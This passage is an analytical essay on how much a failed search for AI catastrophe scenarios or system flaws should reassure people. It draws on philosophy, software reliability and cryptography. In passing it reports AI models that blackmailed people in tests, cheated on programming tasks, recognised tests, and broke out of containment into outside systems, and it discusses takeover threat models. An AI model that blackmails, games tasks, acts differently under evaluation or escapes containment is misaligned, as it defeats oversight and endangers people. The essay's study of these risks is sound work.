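Cowen has a better argument than any of these. He observes that it is easier to destroy than to create, so a person who reasons about the future from a blank slate will find stories of ruin easier to tell and will grow gloomier the longer he goes on. If clever people can tell a persuasive story of disaster about almost any radical technology, dangerous or not, then such a story about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. A gloomy scholar in 1450 could have predicted, largely correctly, that printing would feed religious wars, and Cowen would still say that people should have gone ahead with it.

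This is a good reason for concerned experts to discount some of their own scenarios. But discounting weak evidence only takes them back to the credence they started with, and Cowen doesn't say what that should be. Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean 33% (his own estimate at the time), 5% or 1%. The good record of earlier technologies isn't enough to determine the starting credence, partly because nobody could look back on a record that included human extinction. Cowen's call to take the plunge also needs an estimate of what we would lose by waiting, since a small risk might be worth running for a large enough benefit.

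However, Alexander's rule for total ignorance has a flaw. He says that anyone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose you then learn only that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plimmish or drund. Giving each option 50% adds up to 150%. Someone who knows nothing can't assign a probability until they decide how to divide up the possibilities, which was Alexander's own objection to the list of alien visitors. So radical uncertainty about AI makes neither 50% nor zero the default.

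### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that people can be confident of losing to a superintelligent AI without knowing what it would do. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to playing chess against a leading program such as Stockfish. A person can't predict the program's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does, but she can predict that she will lose.

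The comparison is right about chess, and it shows that a prediction doesn't need a detailed story behind it. Like the patent examiner, the chess player knows the result from a general rule. But the conclusion about AI depends on four features of chess that may not carry over.

Engineers build the chess program Stockfish to win, and it chooses every move for that purpose. An AI system trained to predict text and then to carry out thousands of different tasks may have no single aim that it pursues everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to know what a future system would want, but they must assume it would want something steadily enough to plan for it and overcome obstacles. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that finish long projects, so this assumption is not far-fetched, but it still needs evidence of its own.

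Chess players also have opposed interests, because one can win only if the other doesn't. Most dealings between people aren't like that. A patient gains from having a doctor who knows far more than he does, and skill alone doesn't turn the doctor into an opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI needn't hate people to kill them. They argue that if it pursued almost any goal hard enough, people would die as a side effect, much as animals die when builders clear a wood. The comparison with chess is therefore not enough, and they need a separate argument that the system's goals will be harmful.

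The program's superiority is an established fact. Chess players have ratings based on their results, and the standard formula turns the difference between two ratings, *D*, into the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. These figures are backed by an enormous number of games, but there are none between humanity and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can define a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, but then the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build one and how soon.

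Finally, chess is a closed game in which both sides start with equal forces. An ordinary club player will beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts with only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces. In noughts and crosses, no amount of intelligence can beat a careful child, because the game leaves so little room for skill. In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. On the other hand, an AI system acting in the world could try bribery and persuasion, which a chess program can't, and both sides would have options that nobody has listed. How much people's advantages matter depends on how far intelligence can make up for a weak starting position outside a game, which the chess results don't show.

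If an AI system is far better than people at achieving its goals, has a goal whose pursuit people couldn't survive, and has enough freedom to act, then our inability to describe its plan is no reason for reassurance. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that all three conditions will hold.

### Can anyone test such a warning?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested against evidence. They ask that a theory about future systems also predict something about present ones. Otherwise, they argue, it is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation anyone could make would count against it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Their company, Mechanize, builds AI and would suffer if governments acted on the warnings, which is a reason to check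 their claims carefully but doesn't refute them.

The theory is that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate well and ended up producing people who love ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails. Evolution can act on a brain only through the genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, so they think it is more like upbringing than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone thinks charging interest is wrong, for example, will very probably think so too.

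Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems, in an online appendix to the book. Barnett and colleagues list six items, including models that blackmailed people in tests, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They reply that none of this is alien, since people blackmail and cheat and Hitler was a person, and that a theory of "human drives" fits the examples better.

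The examples don't settle the matter. AI models learn from human writing, so their misconduct would probably look human whether or not their underlying preferences were human. If the examples are about equally likely under both theories, they give little reason to prefer either. Human drives aren't very reassuring either, since people have often tried to seize power. Barnett and colleagues point out that such misconduct is rare in AI systems, as it is in people. Rarity is a good defence when the harm is a chatbot insulting a customer, but a poor one when a system could do irreversible harm on a single occasion.

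There is also a tension in their case. If the theory predicts nothing, evidence can't count against it, yet they write that it "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing this. They would presumably answer that the theory looks testable until the results come in. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee today's language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then claiming that the theory had allowed for both.

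Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that a chatbot's friendliness is "just not very much evidence", because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, and one could list many sinister motives for sharing food, but nobody should believe she is without specific evidence. They are right that a list of sinister motives proves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that "most possible goals" behind friendly role-playing would end badly comes close to this mistake, because possible goals needn't be equally likely.

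Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument on the narrower point about friendly words. A company trains a system to be friendly by correcting it thousands of times, whereas nobody trained the colleague to bake that way. The trained manner would appear whatever the system's preferences were, so it is weak evidence of them. Misbehaviour that training was meant to remove is stronger evidence, much as a witness is more believable when she testifies against her own interest. An observer still has to allow for the possibility that researchers set up a test to provoke it.

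Their other reply is that the decisive test comes too late, because AI systems are too weak to kill everyone before a certain point, and after it a single failure is fatal. They conclude that engineers must get the solution right on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but too weak to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can watch for problems and fix them. OpenAI's models became far easier to direct between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed faults and corrected them.

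Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried. Rather than risk a collapse, people can put half the load on it and look for cracks. Finding none is reassuring if the bridge is made of steel that bends before it breaks, but a bridge made of brittle iron may look perfect until it snaps. Barnett and colleagues in effect think AI is like the steel, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is like the iron. A gradual increase in AI capability gives people a chance to run tests, but it doesn't guarantee that a system which passes them will still be safe when it is more capable. But if the engineer calls the bridge brittle only after the half-load test finds no cracks, critics can fairly complain that she would let no test result count against her claim.

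### Predictions about weaker systems

A concerned expert who can't describe the path to a catastrophe can still predict how weaker systems will behave. She might predict that as systems grow more capable, they will more often use methods their users have forbidden, even after training meant to stop it. She might also predict that they will behave worse when they have reason to think nobody is watching, and that developers who train away one kind of cheating will find another in its place. A sceptic like Barnett should predict that each of these problems will shrink from one version to the next. Both would need to say in advance which systems they mean, how much change would count, and by when.

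Events in 2026 came close to such a test. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while they were being tested. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on AI agents that had reached outside systems without authorisation.

Concerned experts see the breach as an early example of what they fear. They think the models treated a boundary as one more obstacle, and that a more capable system that did the same would be harder to catch. Yann LeCun thinks the breach happened because people built a flawed container, and that the remedy is to build a better one.

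The breach also fits a prediction that Barnett and colleagues made eight months earlier. They expected a period in which AI systems would be "powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not others", and people would notice problems and correct them. In this case the models got out and people noticed. Each side can therefore say that its theory allowed for the event, so it should not change either side's view much. It is stronger evidence against a cruder scepticism, which holds that AI systems only produce text and could never reach a computer that nobody had given them access to. By the end of July, there was an example of the route that these sceptics would have found unimaginable in June.

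The two readings differ more in what they predict. If the problem is faulty containment, breaches should become rarer as developers fix the faults, even as the models improve. If the problem is that capable systems get around barriers to reach their goals, they should keep finding ways out that the fixes didn't cover, and some should try to hide it. A year or two of honest incident reports, including how many tests developers ran and how many went wrong, would favour one reading over the other without anyone having to describe how a catastrophe would happen.

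## When a failed search for a flaw is evidence that there is none

Suppose a sceptic has tried to work out how AI could cause a catastrophe and has come up with nothing. How much this failed search should reassure her depends on how likely she was to find a way it could happen if there was one. A guest who looks round a hotel room and sees no elephant can be sure there isn't one, but the same look can't make him nearly so sure that there are no bedbugs.

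### The search rule

The multiplication rule for odds makes this exact. The claim is that a system has a failure mode, a specific way of going wrong. The evidence is that somebody looked for one and found nothing. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found a failure mode if there is one. If there is one, the search comes up empty with probability 1 − *d*. If there isn't, the search is certain to come up empty, provided the searcher never raises false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − *d*, and so:

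odds of a flaw after an empty search = prior odds × (1 − *d*)

Suppose an editor thinks there is an even chance that a page contains a misprint. She gives it to a proofreader who catches 90% of misprints, and he finds nothing. Her odds that the page contains a misprint fall from 1:1 to 0.1:1, which is a credence of 9%. If he were tired and caught only 20% of misprints, her credence would fall to 44%. If he couldn't read the language and caught 2% by luck, it would fall to 49.5%. The table gives the same calculation for editors who start with other credences.

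| Detection probability | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 9.8% | 49.5% | 89.8% |

Failing to imagine a flaw is some evidence that there is none if the search had any chance of succeeding, but that evidence is often very weak. Even a good search won't make people agree if their initial estimates were far apart. After the careful proofreader reports finding no errors, one editor puts the chance that an error remains at 1% and another puts it at 47%, and both have reasoned correctly.

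If a searcher sometimes raises false alarms, reporting a flaw in a sound system with probability *a*, the likelihood ratio for an empty search becomes (1 − *d*) / (1 − *a*). The driver's mechanic sometimes warned owners of sound brakes, so his silence would have cut her odds to a seventh rather than a tenth. Tyler Cowen's point that stories of ruin are easy to tell suggests that *a* is high for AI. If someone who often invents disasters for safe technologies fails to invent one, his failure is weaker evidence of safety than the simple rule implies. It is no evidence at all if he is just as likely to invent one for a safe technology as for a dangerous one.

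The rule also applies to a concerned expert who has looked for a way to make very capable AI safe and found none. Her failure is evidence that no such way exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely she was to find one in the time she had, if one existed.

### More searchers

If ten proofreaders, each with a detection probability of 0.2, read the page independently and find nothing, the editor multiplies her odds that it contains an error by 0.8 ten times, or by about 0.107. Her credence falls from 50% to about 10%. One careful proofreader with a detection probability of 0.9 would lower it by about as much.

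But suppose the mistake could be a wrong date for a battle, and none of the proofreaders knows any history. Wrong dates are then a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that all the searchers would miss for the same reason. Say 30% of the mistakes the page might contain are of this kind, and each proofreader has a 20% chance of catching any other. If there is a mistake, the chance that all ten miss it is:

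0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.375

This leaves the editor with a 27% chance that the page contains a mistake, not 10%. If ten more proofreaders also found nothing, the chance would fall only to 24%, and no number of them could bring it below 23%. If the page contains a mistake that the first ten missed, there is an 80% chance that it is a wrong date. She would do better to hire one historian who catches half of all wrong dates and nothing else, because if the historian found nothing, the chance of a mistake would fall from 27% to 18%.

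Searchers can miss the same things without sharing a complete blind spot. Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write the same program, hoping that the versions will fail on different occasions, so that when one fails the others can outvote it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reported experiments in which this helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar errors. Some inputs were also harder than others, so when one version failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it too. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still judged the evidence of some gain clear.

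The same thing happens with searches for flaws. Suppose half of the possible flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each searcher has a 39% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding a hard one. The average is still 20%, but after ten searchers find nothing, the editor's probability that there is a flaw is now 31%, because ten searchers almost always miss a hard flaw even though they almost never miss an easy one.

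An editor can estimate how likely a proofreader is to catch a misprint by planting twenty and counting how many he finds. This won't reveal a blind spot they share, because the editor can only plant mistakes she has thought of.

### "I see none, so there is none"

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist. William Rowe described a fawn that suffers for days after a forest fire and then dies. He said that however hard we try, we can see no good that would justify God in allowing this. He concluded that there probably is no such good, and so no all-powerful and perfectly good God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Stephen Wykstra called this a "noseeum" argument, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

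Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, compare Rowe to a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, looks at it closely, sees no viruses and proposes to use it. He would have seen none even if they were there. Under Wykstra's condition, a person may treat evidence as strong support for a claim only if she can reasonably believe that the evidence would probably be different if the claim were false. Wykstra and Perrine take "strong" to mean enough to move someone from an open mind, at about 50%, to belief, at about 99%, and "probably be different" to mean that the same evidence would have a probability below 0.5 if the claim were false.

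For an empty search to be evidence that a system has no flaw, Wykstra's condition requires, at minimum, that the detection probability *d* be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, an editor who began by thinking a mistake 50% likely would still think it 33% likely after finding none. To be 99% sure there was no mistake, she would need *d* to be about 0.99. A search that fails the condition can still be weak evidence, because the condition only limits what counts as strong evidence.

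A sceptic who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe because she can't think of how it would happen must therefore believe that she would probably have thought of a way if there were one. Wykstra's allies say that people are as badly placed to see God's reasons as an infant is to judge its parents' plans. A concerned expert can say something similar about people trying to guess a superintelligent machine's methods. But this only removes a reason for reassurance. Similarly, Wykstra's reply to Rowe doesn't show that God exists, and an atheist can accept it.

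The main objection comes from Justin McBrayer, who thinks the condition rules out ordinary evidence. He imagines a man with a lottery ticket who learns that there are a million tickets and concludes that he will lose. The inference is plainly sound, but the condition seems to forbid it, because the man would have learned the same thing even if he were about to win.

Wykstra and Perrine answer that McBrayer has misread "if the claim were false". He imagines the actual world with only the draw changed, whereas they mean the conditional probability of the evidence given that the man wins. Suppose the man first thought it equally likely that there was one ticket or a million. If he wins, he was almost certainly in the one-ticket lottery, and the chance that he would have heard "a million" is about one in a million, so the condition is easily met. The arithmetic in this reply seems right to me,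 and the reply also brings Wykstra's condition into line with the search rule.

Other critics say that the condition leads to a much wider scepticism. If people can't expect to see God's reasons, they can't conclude that God isn't deceiving them about the age of the Earth just because they see no reason for him to do so. One reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can know how old the Earth is without first ruling out such a deception. Under the search rule, a flaw that nobody could ever detect has a *d* of zero, so a failed search leaves its probability at the prior. Tests therefore can't refute the claim that today's AI systems are hostile and hide it perfectly, but people would need some other reason to give that claim a high prior.

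### When nobody can find a rival theory

Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because years of effort have produced no alternative to it. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that this can be rational even without any direct test. They ask whether a theory is "empirically adequate", meaning consistent with all past and future observations, and they suppose that it has some unknown number of rivals that fit the existing data equally well. Their proof needs five assumptions:

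- For someone who already knew the number of rivals, the failure to find one would say nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists' skill and equipment, is independent of the number of rivals.
- Having more rivals never makes scientists less likely to find one, and a harder problem never makes them more likely to.
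- Having more rivals never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
- The person isn't already certain of the number of rivals, and for at least two numbers she thinks possible, the smaller makes both an empty search and an adequate theory more likely.

The proof compares every possible number of rivals, *i*, with every other, *k*. Write *t* for the chance that the theory is adequate given that number, and *f* for the chance that scientists find no rival. The support that an empty search gives to the theory is a weighted sum of terms of this form:

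(*tᵢ* − *tₖ*) × (*fᵢ* − *fₖ*)

Neither *t* nor *f* decreases as the number of rivals falls, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The last assumption guarantees that at least one term is positive. The result still holds if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as the person isn't certain that there are.

The proof doesn't establish how much support the theory gains. Dawid and colleagues admit that scientists may have found nothing because the problem is too hard for them, and that a failed search may support this explanation more than it supports the theory. Suppose a physicist thinks her theory is equally likely to have rivals or to have none. She puts the chance that it is adequate at 90% if it has none and 30% if it has some, so her overall credence in it is 60%. She also thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case her colleagues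 would find an existing rival 90% of the time, or hard, in which case they would find it 2% of the time. If they find nothing, her credence in the theory rises from 60% to 69%, while her credence that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 64%.

A sceptic about AI risk who looks for a failure mode and finds none should likewise become a little more confident that there is none, but she should also suspect more strongly that she isn't good at finding them.

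van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects instead that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without direct evidence. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid concedes that nobody can show that the argument is significant on its own. He thinks it needs a track record, because a lack of known rivals is stronger evidence when earlier theories in the same field also had none and went on to pass their tests. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles come to have mass. From the 1980s they knew of no alternative to it, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particle it predicted, which it did in 2012.

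### The theories nobody thought of

The obvious weakness of the no-alternatives argument, according to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), is that there may be alternatives nobody has conceived. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued for this worry from history in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford argues that scientists throughout history have failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they held.

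Charles Darwin's theory of heredity is one of Stanford's main examples. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material.

Stanford criticizes reasoning by elimination, in which someone accepts a conclusion after ruling out its competitors. A doctor who rules out every disease but one can trust the diagnosis only if the right disease was on her list. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already raised this problem for physics, asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, a seminar handout on Stanford). Stanford thinks the historical record shows that the list of hypotheses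 in fundamental science is usually incomplete.

Critics reply that an alternative one scientist fails to think of may still occur to others. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011) examines two answers to this criticism and finds both inadequate. It adds that Stanford gives no evidence that today's theories probably have rivals nobody has thought of. The critics' point fits the case of heredity, where Darwin missed an idea but his cousin Francis Galton thought of something close to it within a few years. Still, people with the same training may share a blind spot, so a community can search less well than its size suggests.

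Stanford's cases are evidence that the detection probability is low, but to measure it, a historian would also have to count the times scientists found the better theory promptly. Somebody eventually found every missed theory in Stanford's record, so the chance of success grew as the search went on. The Higgs and Darwin's particles suggest that the detection probability varies widely between fields and periods. To judge a search that finds no dangers in AI, it would help to have a record from a field such as lockmaking or cryptography, where some people design systems and others try to defeat them.

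### What a clean run of tests can show

Testing is a kind of search that people can repeat thousands of times, which makes its limits easier to calculate. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its trials, each independent of the rest. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So *n* trials without a failure put a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of roughly:

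3 / *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when some were reporting operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%. If the true rate were above 3%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no deaths in 100 operations. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3%. To say how probable a given death rate is, the surgeon also needs a prior.

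Littlewood and Strigini used a prior meant to represent complete ignorance and calculated that a program which has run for a time *t* without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to watch the program run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Aviation rules did ask for safety on that scale, with less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. If engineers test a program for a thousand hours and claim it will run safely for a million, nearly all their confidence must come from something other than the test.

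Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testers tend to find the most frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from one military command system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

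The same arithmetic applies to past inventions. Scott Alexander counted about a hundred major ones that humanity survived. If we treat them as a hundred trials with no failures, the chance that the next one causes extinction has an upper limit of about 3%. That limit is compatible with a sceptic's estimate of one in a thousand, but also with a risk that most people would think worth acting on. The calculation also assumes that AI belongs in the same class as inventions like the plough and the steam engine.

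All these figures hold only if the trials resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could test a program in one environment and then calculate how reliable it would be in another. Their 2011 paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that faster computers had made far longer tests feasible. The doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test set-up, including the means of judging which results are correct.

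Suppose that 1% of a system's later use is unlike anything in its tests. Even after a million clean trials, the system might fail in all of those cases. The upper limit on its overall failure rate is therefore about 1%, rather than the three in a million that would apply if the tests had covered every kind of use, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 1%.

The conditions in which AI systems are used can differ from those in which they were tested. Users give them new tasks, and some users try to make them misbehave, which is unlike drawing trials at random. Companies give them access to more tools and money than testers did. Models have also become better at recognising tests, as Bengio and colleagues reported, so a model could behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Even if conditions stay the same, heavier use can produce failures that testing missed. A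 million trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of three in a million, which would mean 30 failures a day for a system that carries out ten million tasks a day.

Companies can narrow the gap by releasing a system in stages, so that real use at one stage serves as the test for the next. Barnett and colleagues expect progress to work much this way. Littlewood and Strigini thought stepwise improvement was good practice, but convincing only when each change is small and engineers understand how the parts affect one another. They warned that a repair to complex software can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how much worse it makes things.

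## Security systems that their designers could not break

Cryptographers design ciphers, which scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. They also try to break each other's ciphers. Because they publish both the designs and the attacks, they have a public record, which people arguing about AI lack, of how often designers who could find no flaw in their own work turned out to be wrong.

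### Schneier's law

In 1998, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier was seeing about two new ciphers from amateurs every week, and he addressed a memo to their inventors in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. "Anyone, from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer," he wrote, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break." It is much harder to create one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis. He thought the only way to prove that an algorithm is that strong is to let the best cryptographers spend years trying to break it.

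In *Schneier's Law*, a later blog post, Schneier credits earlier writers with the general idea. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, wrote in 1864 that everyone even slightly acquainted with deciphering had a "strong conviction" that he could construct a cipher nobody else could read. The historian David Kahn thought that few false ideas had taken such a hold on intelligent men as the belief that they could invent an unbreakable cipher if they tried. The writer Cory Doctorow named Schneier's version in 2004 and worded it to cover all security systems.

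Schneier's complaint is about evidence rather than the vanity that Babbage and Kahn described. Even a modest inventor can make the mistake of treating his own failure to break his cipher as evidence that nobody else will break it. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, made this mistake as a student in the early 1970s. In a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, he recalls devising a scheme that he thought would defeat even government intelligence agencies. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where students were asked to break it as homework.

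People also make this mistake in products that others depend on. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) discusses a protocol for electricity grids whose designers included a home-made component. Two researchers showed that an attacker could defeat that component with as few as four queries.

### Why the designer's own search counts for so little

A failed search is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there was one. A designer's failed search provides little evidence, even though nobody knows the system better, because he repairs each flaw he finds, looks again, and announces the design only once he can see nothing wrong with it. Bad ciphers reach that point as well as good ones. The designer would say "I can't break it" whether or not a flaw remained, so his statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

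The number of flaws the designer removed along the way does matter, and it depends on his skill. Suppose he eventually notices each flaw with probability *s*, independently of the others, and his repairs introduce no new ones. If his first draft had *n* flaws, the finished design has none with probability *s*ⁿ.

| Chance of noticing a given flaw | No flaws left, starting with 10 | No flaws left, starting with 100 |
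|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

All three of these designers can truthfully say that they could not break their own system. To tell them apart, an outsider has to find out how good each one is at spotting flaws, and the best evidence is their record of breaking other people's systems. Schneier therefore advises asking anyone who declares a system secure, "Who the hell are you?" and then what they have broken. Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, told Zimmermann that he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a lot of time cracking codes. When Zimmermann remarked that almost nobody in commercial cryptography met that standard, Snow agreed and said this made the agency's job much easier.

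Outside reviewers help, but their failure to break a system can also be uninformative. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke the new version in two days. It broke the third version too, but the fourth was still unbroken after the 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client was satisfied.

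Schneier thought the client was in one way worse off than before. His first algorithm had a flaw that any competent cryptographer would have spotted, whereas the new one had no obvious flaw and came with a written analysis to show to customers. The 40 hours were some evidence in its favour, but the three earlier failures were evidence that this designer tended to leave flaws. Schneier compares the algorithm to a bridge that has stood for a month, built by an engineer whose last three bridges fell down.

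Bruce Schneier accepts the cycle of breaking and repairing, which produced most of the good systems in use. But it takes far more people and time than one contract can pay for. His team spent over 1,000 hours attacking Twofish, its own cipher, and he still wanted outsiders to study it for years.

A single flaw can make a cipher worthless, and attackers search for it deliberately. Schneier (1999), in *Security in the Real World*, contrasts this with safety engineering, which guards against random faults. Security engineers face an adversary who repeatedly makes the wrong thing fail at the wrong time, so passing random tests is weaker evidence that a system is secure. If a program reveals its key in response to one input in a trillion, a million random trials will almost certainly miss that input. Ordinary users may never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

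The attacker also chooses which part of a system to attack. Schneier describes art thieves in California who cut through the walls of houses with a chainsaw, so the quality of the locks made no difference. Even a mathematical proof of security applies only when its assumptions hold. A one-time pad scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message, and nobody can break it if the users keep each key secret and never reuse it. Soviet agencies used theirs improperly, and American codebreakers read some of the messages.

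### Sixty-nine ciphers

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements that would withstand one, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions, many from leading experts. *The year in post-quantum crypto* (Bernstein and Lange, 2018) reports that 8 of the 69 had already come under attack by the end of that year.

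In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 designs up to 1 November 2023. He counted a design as broken if researchers had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, the widely used cipher whose security NIST had set as the minimum. When the evidence was unclear, he counted the design as unbroken.

| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
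|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

About half of the designs failed, although presumably none of their designers had been able to break them. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on about 20 of the 33 broken designs, and some of these attacks took seconds. For the others, they had only estimated how much computation an attack would need, and some of those attacks still need far too much to be carried out. But Bernstein stresses that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

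In the first round of public review, reviewers broke 21 of the 33 designs in about a year, so they caught at most 64% of the flawed designs, and the share will be lower if more of the 69 turn out to have flaws. Someone who knew only the eventual totals would have put the chance that a given design was flawed at 33 in 69, or 48%. If the design survived the first round, the chance fell to 12 in 48, or 25%, which is still more than most people would accept in a cipher that protects their bank details.

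NIST's experts then chose 26 designs for the second round. Bernstein left out two that he counted as new and traced the rest back to 28 of the original submissions, since some merged two or three earlier entries. By his count, NIST picked 10 bad submissions, while a random choice of 28 from the 48 survivors would have included about 7 on average. He calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than once in a hundred times. But the calculation treats each break as independent, and he acknowledges that four related designs, all chosen by NIST, fell to the same attack.

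Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast ciphers, which may tend to be less secure, and that attackers may have concentrated on the designs NIST chose. Only 2 of the 20 designs NIST did not choose have failed, but if attackers studied those designs less, that may explain part of their better record.

### SIKE

One of the designs NIST chose was SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Each side takes a secret walk through a huge network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves, then announces where it ended up, along with some extra information the other side needs. An eavesdropper has to reconstruct the walk. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, a conference talk by Castryck and Decru (2023), reports that David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced the underlying method in 2011 and that NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition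 on 5 July 2022.

Less than four weeks later, these two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack. The extra information let them check a guess about a small part of the walk without knowing the rest, as if a combination lock clicked whenever one wheel was in the right place. In the smallest version of SIKE, the secret is a number with 137 digits in base three, so it has 3¹³⁷ possible values, but someone who can check a digit or two at a time needs only a few hundred guesses.

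In the preliminary version of *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2022) reported breaking the smallest version of SIKE in about 62 minutes and the largest in under 21 hours. They used a single core of an ageing Intel Xeon processor, according to Communications of the ACM. Others soon sped up the attack, and one team recovered a key from the largest version in 11 seconds. Schneier (2022), in *SIKE Broken*, called the design broken "really badly".

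The central idea in the attack came from a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIKE's underlying method existed. The cryptographers who studied SIKE lacked the knowledge to see how to use it, and nobody knew which kind of specialist to ask. That was changing by 2022, when Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were independently pursuing related ideas. Earlier researchers had also broken variants of the method that used lopsided parameters, which hinted at trouble.

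Eleven years of failed attacks gave people some reason to trust SIKE, and other designs with a similar history remain unbroken. But this was not enough reason to rely on SIKE alone, and NIST had not done so. SIKE's designers withdrew it, and NIST later chose a cipher called HQC for standardisation. Most of the leading designs relied on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to *Energy Consumption Framework and Analysis of Post-Quantum Key-Generation on Embedded Devices* (2025), NIST wanted other kinds of designs in case someone found a weakness in the lattice-based ones.

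Researchers in machine learning have had similar disappointments, repeatedly publishing defences for their systems that other people then defeated by testing them harder.
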